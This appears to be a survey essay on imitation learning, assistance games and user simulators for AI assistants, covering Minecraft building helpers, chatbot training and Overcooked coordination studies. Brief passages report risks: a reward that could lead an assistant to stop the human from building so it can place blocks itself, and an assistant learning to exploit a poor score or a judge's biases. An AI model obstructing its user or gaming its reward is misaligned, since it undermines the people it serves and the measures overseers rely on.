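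Swamy and colleagues tested a similar problem more thoroughly, averaging 100 trials of 2,000 steps at each setting. Under some settings, the copy picked a machine at random and stayed with it, doing no better than chance. Small changes to the settings could make it go from matching the expert to failing completely, or the reverse. A learner that made the correct calculation matched the expert wherever the payouts carried any information. In simulated control tasks, copies performed worse when given access to their history. Swamy and colleagues call the repetition "latching" and cite earlier reports of it in the steering, braking and acceleration of self-driving systems.

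Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, which resembles DAgger. The learner chooses an action, which stays in the history. An expert who knows the goal then reveals the action they would have taken, and the loss depends on the probability the learner gave to the expert's action. The learner therefore trains on histories that contain its own uninformed choices.

More recordings cannot replace the expert. Suppose the learner places stone where the recorded worker placed brick. The recording does not show what would have happened next, and the learner cannot switch to another recording that begins with stone, because the worker in that one may have had a different plan. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the bias remains, no matter how large the model is or how many recordings there are, unless the designer adds assumptions about what was hidden.

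The bias fades when the goal is clear from what the copy can see. An assistant asked for a brick wall has little to infer, so the problem is probably small when a chatbot gets a clear request and larger when the request is vague. The bias should also be weaker if the copied helper had no inside information. The Minecraft copy was first trained to imitate builders who had such information, and nobody has tested how much of the bias remained after fine-tuning.

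### Partners unlike those in the recordings

An assistant that does what the user would do next does not always give her the help she needs. Laidlaw and colleagues make this objection to autocomplete tools, arguing that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, not merely predict or replace them. If a builder is about to finish a wall, an assistant that correctly predicts her next action will work on the same wall, while a human helper would start on the roof.

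Helper demonstrations show someone complementing a partner, but only the partners in the recordings. Suppose that in every session the builder starts with the walls and the helper takes the roof. One model trained to copy the helper might learn to go to the roof, and another might learn to go to whichever part the builder has left alone. Both match the recordings perfectly, so they get the same loss. If a user starts with the roof, the first model gets in the way, while the second helps by working on the walls.

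Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*. They study a coordinator, such as a route-planning app, that recommends actions to several people and learns from recordings of an expert coordinator. Matching the recordings is enough if everybody follows the recommendations, but if one person departs from them, the group can reach situations that aren't in the recordings, where the learned coordinator's recommendations may be useless.

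Tang and colleagues construct a game in which the copy matches the expert in every recorded situation, but a participant has much more to gain by ignoring the copy than by ignoring the expert. The difference grows in proportion to the length of the game. Unlimited recordings of the same kind would not reduce it, because they would all follow the same path. The people in this model pursue their own interests, while a builder and her assistant want the same house, so the result applies to them only by analogy. But in both cases the copy lacks any record of what the expert would have done if the partner had acted differently.

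Tang and colleagues propose either asking an expert about new situations, as in DAgger, or using recordings that already cover the situations a partner could bring about. For plain cloning, the bound on the copy's disadvantage is inversely proportional to a measure of this coverage.

Later theory keeps the coverage requirement but relaxes it somewhat. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) studies games between two opponents and links how well the recordings cover one player's departures from the usual strategy to the number of recordings that cloning needs. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) measures coverage by general features of the situations rather than by each situation and action separately, which never requires more coverage and can require much less.

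Users also adapt to the assistant they have. A builder will leave the third roof to an experienced player who got the first two right, but may stop leaving anything to a copy that has misplaced two blocks, or follow it around to check its work. The session then becomes less like the recordings, even if the copy behaved almost exactly like the helper at the start. The Minecraft recordings show one helper with at most five builders, and another hundred sessions with the same people would add little variety in how builders respond to their helper.

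### Whether more demonstrations solve the problem

The largest test of cloned helpers among these studies comes from DeepMind, whose Interactive Agents Team built a virtual house called the Playhouse. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and another, the solver, carries out the instructions and answers the questions. A setter might ask the solver to put a book on a blue shelf, or to say whether there is a duck in an unfurnished room. The team cloned the solver. Because the setter states the goal in words, much less of it is hidden from the solver than in the Minecraft game.

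*Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports training an agent on 275,676 five-minute episodes, about 30,000 times as many sessions as the Minecraft copy had. The agent learned by cloning and by judging whether an image and a sentence came from the same recording, without any reward. In live sessions, human setters who were not trying to make the agent fail judged more than 70% of interactions successful, 75% of the rate that human solvers achieved.

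The team trained agents on amounts of data ranging from one sixteenth of the recordings to the full set, and setters gave higher ratings to agents trained on more. Larger networks also did better. The loss on unseen recordings predicted ratings poorly. In every case, setters rated the agent lower when the team stopped training at the lowest loss than when it continued training. The agent also needed new recordings to learn new commands. It could not clear a table until it had trained on examples of people doing so, though about an hour of examples was enough.

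*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the team added human feedback a year later. Raters watched 364,690 episodes and made about 5.1 million marks showing where the solver moved towards the goal or away from it. The team trained a reward model on these marks, then trained the cloned agent further with a mixture of cloning and reinforcement learning. Setters judged 89% of its interactions successful, which was 93% of the human rate.

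On a test where the task was to put one object next to another, the cloned agent stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Adding the reward roughly doubled the success rate, and the rewarded agent also beat a clone with more than twice as many parameters. The plateau came from training longer on the same recordings, but the 2021 results suggest that new recordings would still have helped.

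Many of the raters' marks applied to the agent's own behaviour, including in situations it got into by mistake, which recordings of two people could not show. DAgger collects the same kind of information but needs someone to work out the right action, while these raters only had to recognise a mistake. In some sessions, a second person took control when the agent was failing and then handed it back, which produced examples of recovery. However, the team did not train the agent with partners who could adapt. During reinforcement learning, the program replayed a recorded setter step by step, so the setter could not react to the agent.

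Neither Playhouse study measured uplift, because they compared the agent with human solvers and didn't test whether a setter and agent together did better than a setter alone. In the 2021 recordings, an instruction took an average of 39 seconds to play out, and the setter might have done simple tasks faster without a solver.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, survey robotic systems that learn from demonstrations across many robots, from simulation and from feedback on real attempts. They say these sources have expanded what robots can do, but argue that better models alone will not make robots reliable. A robot that recognises a new cup may still be unable to grip it, and a motion that suits one arm may be impossible for another. This is a judgement about the field, not a measurement of how success rises with the number of demonstrations.

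Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing the cup. A failure like this can leave the robot unable to continue its original plan, so they call for records of what each action actually achieved, along with ways to recover or hand over to a person. Another thousand recordings of clean grasps would not show the robot what to do after a miss.

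## Using the demonstrations to model the person being helped

Laidlaw and colleagues got a poor assistant when they used the 18 Minecraft recordings to train it to copy the helper. When they instead used the recordings to simulate the builder, and trained an assistant by having it practise with that simulated builder, the result was much better. They call this second one the assistance-game assistant.

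### The assistance game

An assistance game is a two-player model in which human and assistant share a reward that depends on a goal, and only the human knows the goal at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues define it with these parts:

- *S*, the possible situations, and *A*_H and *A*_R, the actions open to the human and to the assistant
- Θ, the possible goals, with a probability *p*(*s*₁, θ) for each pairing of a starting situation and a goal
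- *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*_H, *a*_R), the probability that the two players' actions turn situation *s* into *s*′
- *R*(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ), the reward that both players receive at each step
- γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

In the Minecraft game, θ is the blueprint and the reward is the reduction in distance from it. The team set γ to 0.95, so a correct block placed 14 steps from now counts about half as much as one placed now.

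The human's policy π_H(*a* | *s*, θ) can use the goal. The assistant's policy π_R(*a* | *h*) can use only the history *h* of situations and actions so far. Together they earn, on average:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ) ]

A best response to a given human policy is an assistant policy that maximizes J. Waiting to see which wall the builder starts earns no reward at that step, but it raises J if it helps the assistant place more correct blocks later.

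If the designer fixes the human's policy, the human becomes part of the assistant's environment, and finding the assistant's best response is a single-player problem with hidden information. Real people don't follow a fixed policy, however. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the human's best strategy generally depends on what the assistant currently believes about the goal. For example, a builder who wants a brick wall and sees that the assistant thinks the goal is a stone one might correct it before doing anything else.

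Training both sides together would allow for this, but it is harder. In their repeated game, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues showed how to reach about 63% of the best joint result and proved that guaranteeing more is computationally intractable. Laidlaw and colleagues instead fixed the builder, then looked for a best response to it.

### Why ordinary trial and error gave little help

They began with PPO, the standard trial-and-error method, and used a plain clone of the builders as the partner. Each row below is an average over 1,000 houses not used in training.

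| Assistant | House completed | Human actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% ± 1.0 | 200 ± 3 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% ± 1.0 | 203 ± 3 | 0.0% ± 0.8 |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% ± 0.9 | 200 ± 3 | 2.2% ± 0.7 |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% ± 0.9 | 191 ± 3 | 7.2% ± 1.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.0% ± 1.5 |
| AssistanceZero, no search in the test | 80.2% ± 0.9 | 158 ± 3 | 27.3% ± 1.3 |

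PPO easily learned to build a house when given the blueprint, so placing blocks was not the difficulty. Laidlaw and colleagues think it failed without the blueprint because it had to learn to predict the blueprint and act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The reward also depends on the builder's blocks, which the assistant influences only indirectly, and even a sensible guess sometimes loses a point. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks are wrong, so it most easily learns to build nothing.

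The best PPO version used an extra training signal for choosing the right type of block and a reward that counted only the blocks the assistant placed. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

With help from AssistanceZero, the team's own method, the builder took 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed nine percentage points more of the house than the builder did alone. The builder took 1.98 actions per percentage point completed, compared with 2.82 alone.

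### How AssistanceZero works

The method extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing itself. AlphaZero looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves in a search tree. To do this it has to know what position each move leads to and who wins. An assistant in this game knows neither what the builder will do next nor whether a block is correct. AssistanceZero therefore learns to predict both. It uses one network with four outputs, or heads:

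- The policy head gives a probability to each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total discounted reward still to come.
- The goal head gives a probability to each of the ten block types at every position in the blueprint.
- The human-action head gives a probability to each action the builder could take next.

Before each move, the program runs a series of simulations, 100 during training and 20 in the tests. Twenty was roughly what an older graphics card could manage at the speed of the game. Each simulation goes through the same steps:

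1. Starting from the present history, the program picks the assistant action with the highest score: Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N / (1 + n). Here Q is the average result of earlier simulations that tried this action, π is the policy head's probability, N is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and n is the number that chose this action. The second part of the score steers the search towards actions that the policy head favours and the search has seldom tried.
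2. It draws a builder action from the human-action head and works out what the world would look like after both actions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal head's predictions. If a position is empty and the goal head gives brick 80% and air 20%, placing brick there is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that the search has not visited. The network evaluates that history, and the program adds the estimated value to the rewards along the way and updates Q for every action on the path.

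The assistant then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

Looking ahead gives the search a reason to put off uncertain work. Suppose one block is certainly right and another has a 60% chance of being right, with the position otherwise empty in the blueprint. The builder's next action will settle the matter. Placing the uncertain block first earns an expected 0.2 now and 0.95 at the next step, or 1.15 in all. Placing the certain block first earns 1 now, and the assistant can then place the other one only if it belongs there, which adds 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The total is 1.57. (Breaking a wrong block at a third step would narrow the gap but not close it.)

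After each round of play, training adjusts the network to reduce a weighted sum of five losses:

| Loss term | What it trains the network to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Match the action probabilities that the search produced | 1 |
| Value | Predict the discounted reward the pair went on to earn (squared error) | 0.01 |
| Goal | Give high probability to the real blueprint | 3 |
| Goal stability | Stay close to the goal predictions made when the step was first played | 0 rising to 30 |
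| Human action | Give high probability to what the builder really did | 1 |

The weights partly compensate for differences in scale, so a term with a small weight can still be important. The stability term was added because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently. In a smaller test, removing it lowered the assistant's share of the building from 25.2% to 18.1%, though the margins of about five points overlap. Removing the network's memory of earlier steps lowered the share to about zero.

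Two of these losses train the network to imitate. The human-action term is the behavioural cloning loss, but the assistant uses the prediction to plan around the builder instead of performing the predicted action. The policy term trains the network to copy its own search. By the end of training, it copies the search well enough that the assistant helps just as much with the search turned off (last row of the results).

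This training should also avoid the self-delusion that affects clones. The network's input marks which player last changed each position, and the goal head trains on histories that contain the assistant's mistakes, always with the real blueprint as the correct answer. The goal head can therefore learn to infer the blueprint from the builder's actions rather than from the assistant's guesses.

### Choosing a simulated builder

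An assistant trained this way learns to help its practice partner, so the partner has to resemble real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated builders. Two learned to build from reward alone, using PPO and AlphaZero. Three were clones, one trained on sessions where people built alone, one on sessions with a helper, and one on both. The other three used a method called piKL to add search to each of these clones.

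The team measured prediction by cross entropy, which is the cloning loss on recordings held back from training (lower is better). They also measured how much of a house each model built by itself. The clone and the piKL model in this table are the versions trained on all 18 sessions, and the cross entropy is for people building alone.

| Builder | Cross entropy | Built after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
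|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

A cross entropy of 1.89 means that the clone typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about 15%. The figure was 14% for piKL, about one in a thousand for AlphaZero, and about one in 200,000 for PPO. The reward-trained builders find an efficient order of work and stick to it, while people build in many different orders and make mistakes.

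piKL uses the same kind of search as AssistanceZero, but for the simulated human, who can see the blueprint. The clone's probabilities take the place of the policy head in the score. The result is roughly the policy that earns the most reward after a penalty for departing from the clone. The constant *c* sets the balance between the two. At 10, the simulated builder finished 39% of the house in three minutes, much faster than people, and its cross entropy rose to 2.28. At 50, it predicted people almost as well as the clone did (1.91) but had built only 65% after ten minutes. The team chose 30, which came closest to human speed.

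To find out which builder made the best training partner, Laidlaw and colleagues trained an AssistanceZero assistant with each of the eight and tested every assistant with all eight, on 100 houses per pairing. Assistants trained with the piKL builders did best overall in both the share of the house completed and the number of human actions needed. Those trained with the reward-only builders did worst. They chose the piKL model trained on all the sessions as the training partner for the assistant that later worked with real people.

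So the clone predicted people's actions best but was not the best practice partner. Cross entropy tests one action at a time, but a practice partner has to build a whole house, and the clone's errors compound. The two models differ by only 0.09 in cross entropy per step, but by 20 percentage points in what they have built after 20 minutes. An assistant that practises with the clone spends much of its training in half-built houses that a person would already have finished. It may also learn to infer too little from the builder's actions, since more of the clone's actions are mistakes. Search corrects many of these errors because it can check each action against the blueprint. The experiment shows which partners worked better but does not separate these explanations.

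Researchers who simulate chatbot users have met a similar problem. One method in *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) fine-tunes a language model on the user's side of recorded conversations, given a general description of what the user wants. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) reports that simulators made this way sound natural but pursue the task very poorly. Its remedy resembles piKL in using the clone only as a starting point, then training it further with rewards for both staying on task and sounding natural. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object to matching a single recorded reply, because the person could have said many other things. They reward the simulator when a judge model can't distinguish its reply from something the user might have written.

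### Simulated users for language assistants

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of simulated user matters to real users of a chatbot. They trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each with a different simulated user and everything else the same.

Four of the simulators used the same 14-billion-parameter model. In the simplest version, the model received instructions to play a human user. The second began each conversation with a real user's opening message, and the third added personas, such as an impatient user or a careless typist. For the fourth, the team fine-tuned the model on the users' messages in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT.

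Each simulated user had a short description of its goal, which was hidden from the assistant. After up to five exchanges, two judge models that had access to the description scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. Reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) then adjusted the assistant to raise its scores. This is close to an assistance game, with the description as the hidden goal and the judges supplying the reward.

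In the human study, 283 people recruited online wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. For at least five turns, each person saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and chose the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. Ties counted as half a win. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the starting model (95% confidence interval 54.3 to 61.8) and 57.3% of comparisons with the assistant trained with the plain role-playing model (53.4 to 61.1). The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 50.6% of comparisons with the starting model (46.5 to 54.9), so its training made no detectable difference to real users.

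The assistant trained with the role-playing user had still increased its training reward a lot. Judges scored it 88.5 out of 100 with that user, compared with 68.5 for the starting model. With the fine-tuned simulator as the user, it scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with that simulator scored 82.5. It had learned to do well with cooperative, predictable people like the role-playing user.

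More realistic role-play narrowed the gap with the fine-tuned simulator but did not close it. WildBench, a set of 1,024 real tasks with a checklist for each, gives the clearest comparison. The starting model met 51.1% of the checklist items. Training with the three role-playing simulators, from the plainest to the one with personas, raised this to 53.6%, 56.6% and 57.7%, and training with the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 61.5%. A fine-tuned simulator with 32 billion parameters raised it to 64.8%, whereas larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over the plainest role-playing one was largest in creative writing (12.9 points) and not significant in mathematics or coding, where tasks usually have a right answer and success depends less on working out what the user wants.

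Nobody in the study wrote without an assistant, so it measures which assistant people preferred, not how much an assistant improved on what they could do alone. The team also did not train an assistant to copy ChatGPT's side of the same conversations, which would have been the direct counterpart to the Minecraft comparison between copying the helper and simulating the builder.

### The need for a reward

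A Minecraft house can be scored exactly, but most of what people ask of an assistant can't be, and an assistant trained against a poor score can learn to exploit it. Laidlaw and colleagues propose that a language model could judge whether the task was done by the end of a conversation, using a full description that the assistant never sees. The assistant would then get no reward for fooling the simulated user. For code, the hidden goal could be a set of tests, so that the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user had missed. They did not try either idea.

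Suh and colleagues' judges work in much the same way. The team recognised that an assistant may learn a particular judge's biases, such as scoring longer answers higher, so they used three other models to score WildBench. Their human study is better evidence that the gains were real, at least for writing.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate judge. Before answering each reply, the simulated user writes a private reaction that includes a rating from 1 to 5, and this rating serves as the reward. A 1.5-billion-parameter assistant trained this way met 41.4% of WildBench checklist items, up from 28.8%. With the same simulator and an external judge, it met 41.1%, a difference within the spread between runs.

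However, some of the judging now happens earlier, when the training data is prepared. Real users had not recorded their private reactions, so the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, write them for the training conversations. Across 909 conversations, the simulator's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.38 with real people's ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is better than the 0.24 of an untrained model of the same size, but still only a rough guide to what people think.

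The results also suggest that the simulator matters less than Suh and colleagues found. With an external judge, replacing a role-playing simulator with a fine-tuned one raised the checklist score from 39.8% to 40.6%. In the closest comparison from Suh and colleagues, which used an assistant of the same size, the score rose from 37.8% to 42.9%. The two teams used different judges and simulators, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

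### Mistaken models of people

The assistant cannot tell when the simulated user it practises with is unrealistic. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how far off a simulated user can be. They tested one customer-service agent, built on GPT-5.5, and changed only the customer. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% when leading commercial models played the customer. When two small pretrained models played the customer, its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than with real people. Simulators built for the purpose came closer, all producing success rates within 10.3 points of the rate with real people.

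Phan and colleagues respond by training the simulator on users' own reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply, as well as on their words. They also train it to show 13 awkward habits found in real conversations, such as changing the requirements halfway through or refusing to clarify. Agents trained with this simulator scored 29.5 on average with nine simulated users not used in their training, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5, and they scored higher with every one of the nine. The benefit to real customers is still unproven, because all nine were models and Suh and colleagues found that a gain of 20 points with one simulated user led to no gain with people.

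Even a good simulator can become less accurate as the new assistant trains. It learned how people respond to the assistants in the recordings, and the new assistant's conversations become less like the recorded ones. Suh and colleagues suggest starting each practice session partway through a real conversation and simulating only a few turns, or collecting new recordings with the improved assistant and retraining the simulator, as DAgger does for a clone. In short sessions, though, an assistant that never sees more than two turns ahead may not learn that a clarifying question helps later.

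### The cost of practice

Practice takes much more computing than copying. AssistanceZero's 8.2 million training steps, with 100 simulations each, come to roughly 800 million evaluations of the network. Suh and colleagues used 120 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to fine-tune their simulator and about 600 to train one assistant with it, over some 100,000 simulated conversations. Much of that training time was spent running the simulated user and the two judges.

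Naous and colleagues cut the computation by 55% when they dropped the external judge. In Minecraft, almost all the computation is needed for training, since the finished assistant works as well without the search as with it.

Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulated user, using real conversation histories and having the judges score a single reply each time. It met 61.0% of the WildBench checklist items, almost the same as the 61.5% for the assistant that practised with the fine-tuned simulator. They argue that WildBench suits this method because it tests one answer to a fixed history, so its scores can't reflect a useful question asked earlier. In full simulated conversations, the assistant that had practised with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100 depending on the simulated user. The 283 participants never tried the assistant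 trained without a simulator, so we don't know whether they would have noticed the difference.

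## Overcooked: cloned partners and partners trained against clones

Six years before the Minecraft study, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared a clone with an agent that practised with a clone. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. The game became a standard test of how well an AI works with a partner it has never met. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 papers that use the game to study this problem.

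Unlike in the Minecraft game, both cooks know the goal, which is to serve as many soups as possible, so each needs to work out only what the other will do next. They also do the same kind of work, so every recording demonstrates both the worker's role and the helper's.

### The game and its five kitchens

To make a soup, the players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while it cooks, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup served earns the pair 20 points. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stay still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. A game of 400 steps lasts a minute.

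| Layout | What makes it difficult | Can one cook serve a soup alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The space is small and the players easily collide | Yes |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player has a separate room, one closer to the ingredients and the other closer to the serving counter | Yes, from either room |
| Coordination Ring | The players share a narrow loop and have to agree on a direction | Yes |
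| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a central counter is faster than carrying them round it | Yes |
| Forced Coordination | One player has the onions and dishes, the other has the pots and the serving counter | No |

Four of the five layouts therefore have an unassisted baseline. In the fifth, Forced Coordination, a person alone always scores zero, so any partner that passes a few onions and a dish raises the score. The only informative comparison there is between different partners.

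### The recordings and the clones

Carroll and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to play in pairs for about 1,200 steps. They removed unfinished games and games in which the pair scored less than roughly what one person could score alone, which they put at 220 points in Cramped Room, 280 in Asymmetric Advantages, 150 in Coordination Ring and 180 in Counter Circuit. They also used a cut-off of 160 in Forced Coordination, although one person cannot score alone in that layout. This left 12 to 17 games for each layout.

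The team split each layout's games into two random groups and trained a clone on each. One clone served as both a practice partner and an assistant. The other, the proxy, stood in for a human in the tests. Because there were so few recordings, the team gave the clones 64 hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest onion and to the other player, instead of the full grid. The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so the team made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. In the first three layouts in the table, most clones playing with themselves scored about as well as an average person. They scored much lower in Counter Circuit and Forced Coordination.

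The main comparison covered four kinds of partner:

- The plain clone acted as the recorded players had.
- The self-play agent learned by trial and error with a copy of itself.
- The population-trained agent learned in a group of three, in which altered copies of the best agent replaced the worst.
- The clone-trained agent learned by trial and error with the practice clone, which makes it an approximate best response to that clone.

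In most layouts, the clone-trained agent had to begin training with self-play, because agents that practised with a competent clone from the start tended to let it earn all the points and never learned to cook.

When Carroll and colleagues paired each agent with the proxy, the self-play and population-trained agents scored far lower than they did when paired with themselves. The clone-trained agent did better than both, and the plain clone tended to score in between. As in the Minecraft results, practising with a clone produced a better partner than using the clone directly. But the plain clone was paired only with another clone, built in the same way from the same group of players, and never with real people.

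### Results with sixty people

The team recruited 60 people and paired each of them with one of the three other agents for all five layouts. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both rivals in three layouts and about the same as the better rival in the other two. Across all layouts, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (*p* = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (*p* < 0.01). The paper shows the score for each layout only in a bar chart.

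Carroll and colleagues suggest that the results varied with the quality of the clone. In Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, and on one side of Asymmetric Advantages, the clone was a good model of people, and the agent trained with it scored higher with a human partner than two people did together. On the other side of Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the clone was a poor model, and training with it helped the agent less.

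The team left out 41 of about 300 games because the person either did nothing or mostly got in the agent's way, apparently to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over the self-play agent was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). The human study used slightly older versions of the agents, because the team later improved the training settings and reran only the simulations.

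Carroll and colleagues argue that a clone usually can't outperform the people it copied, so the plain clone would have done worse with people than the clone-trained agent did, at least on the layouts where that agent beat pairs of people. This is plausible, but they infer it from other partners' scores, and the argument doesn't cover the layouts where the clone-trained agent did not beat pairs of people.

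### Why a self-play agent gets in the way

In Coordination Ring, two cooks can both walk clockwise or both walk anticlockwise, and either works equally well. A self-play agent practises only with a copy of itself, so the two settle on one direction and never meet head-on. People have no fixed preference, and when a person came the other way, the agent kept walking into them until the person gave way.

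The clone-trained agent had practised with a partner that might come from either side. It tended to adapt to the route the person chose when it was carrying onions, but when it was carrying a plate to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if someone was in the way.

Self-play works much better in competitive games than in cooperative ones, and Carroll and colleagues use a small example to explain why. Suppose an agent in a competitive game picks the option that guarantees it 3 points against a perfect opponent. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent may get 7. In a cooperative game, the agent picks the option worth 8 points if its partner does the right thing. If the partner does something else, both get 1, the worst possible result, so the agent has to plan for its partner's mistakes.

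People can partly make up for an inflexible partner. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always took the same route to the serving counter, even when a person was standing in it, and people learned to keep clear. The proxy could not learn during a game, which may be why the clone-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. If so, tests with clones exaggerate the harm an inflexible partner does to people who have time to adjust.

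### Practice partners made without human data

The clone might have been a good practice partner simply because it was unpredictable. An agent that practises with an erratic partner encounters more situations, whether or not the partner resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but later work gives it some support.

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: one from before training, one from when it had reached half its final score, and one from the end. They then trained another agent with all 96 as partners. Agents trained separately tend to settle on different habits, such as which way to walk round the ring, and the early versions play like beginners.

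In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with changing partners. Pairs served significantly more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with a clone-trained agent, a self-play agent or one trained in a population of 32 (*p* < 0.001 for each). The clone-trained agent again did better than the self-play agent (*p* < 0.001) but did not differ significantly from the population-trained one. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the clone-trained one, though the difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.047).

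The paper presents the scores with people as charts, but the payments roughly indicate their size. Participants earned 10 cents for each dish, and the average bonus was $6.74. That is about 67 dishes in 20 games, or 3.4 per game across all partners and layouts.

Practice with weak players helped the agent cooperate. When its training left out the two early versions of each practice partner, the agent and a cloned test partner delivered 4.7 soups per game instead of 10.6. With an untrained partner, deliveries fell from 8.6 to 1.0. People also scored significantly less with the agent that had practised only with experts.

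The clone-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage in this study. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per layout and used half of that data for the practice clone, whereas Carroll and colleagues had at least twice as many games. However, Strouse and colleagues report that their clones played about as well as those of Carroll and colleagues.

The method also depends on the game's exact score, from which artificial partners can learn to play sensibly without seeing a person play. Strouse and colleagues note that their agents are not designed to infer what people want, and that the method could produce poor partners where the reward does not match how people approach the task.

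Using several clones also adds variety. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, trained agents with 20 clones instead of one, in four new layouts. All 20 clones had learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting values. The agents that practised with all of them still had higher average scores with unfamiliar simulated partners and did better in tests of unusual situations.

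Each test put the agent in a situation where the right action was obvious. For example, a finished soup was sitting on a counter, or the partner had stopped moving and the agent had to take over its work. None of the agents trained by trial and error passed more than 65% of the tests. A hand-written planning program passed 86% of the tests with unusual kitchen situations and 95% of those with unusual partners. When the agent had to remember the partner's earlier behaviour, the program passed 75%.

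Starting practice games from situations in the human recordings improved the test results, but the average score with ordinary simulated partners stayed the same or fell. An agent can therefore become more reliable in rare situations without raising its average score. Knott and colleagues had first tried to measure reliability with real people, but players differed so much that the study would have needed a very large sample.

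### Studies from 2026

In February 2026, *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, by Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, returned to using a clone as the partner. They used a model that processes images and text to write short descriptions of how each recorded player behaved. They trained a clone to follow such a description, and a second network to supply new descriptions during the game. In Cramped Room, this clone scored 151.8 points with a human proxy, compared with 115.8 for an ordinary clone with the proxy. In Asymmetric Advantages, the scores were 227.6 and 215.8. The descriptions improved the clone, but again no real person played with either version.

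The year's other methods mostly follow Strouse and colleagues in building varied practice partners. In May, *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) presented PASD, an agent with two levels. The upper level chooses one of five or six skills (patterns of behaviour), and the lower level carries it out. During training, the agent earns extra reward when a skill looks similar with different partners and distinct from the other skills. This is meant to stop all the skills from becoming the same behaviour.

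The team recruited 25 people, of whom 19 completed games with both PASD and an earlier two-level agent, HiPT. PASD's average score was higher in every layout, by 30% to 75%. The largest relative gain was in Forced Coordination, where scores with HiPT were very low. The average there was 20 points with no variation, so every pair served exactly one soup.

In November, Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners. They trained a set of self-play agents across randomly generated layouts, then trained another agent to work with them, also across many layouts. This agent also had to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do.

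Each of 73 participants played one game with each of six AI partners, on either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained on either layout and four of the others had trained on the layout being played. People also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. But each game lasted only 200 steps. At the solo rates Carroll and colleagues assumed, one person would serve one or two soups in that time, so a single soup changes the score a lot.

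### Uplift over one person

These human studies all measure which AI partner is better, but none had people play alone for comparison, so none measures uplift. Strouse and colleagues included a single-player game, but only to teach participants the controls.

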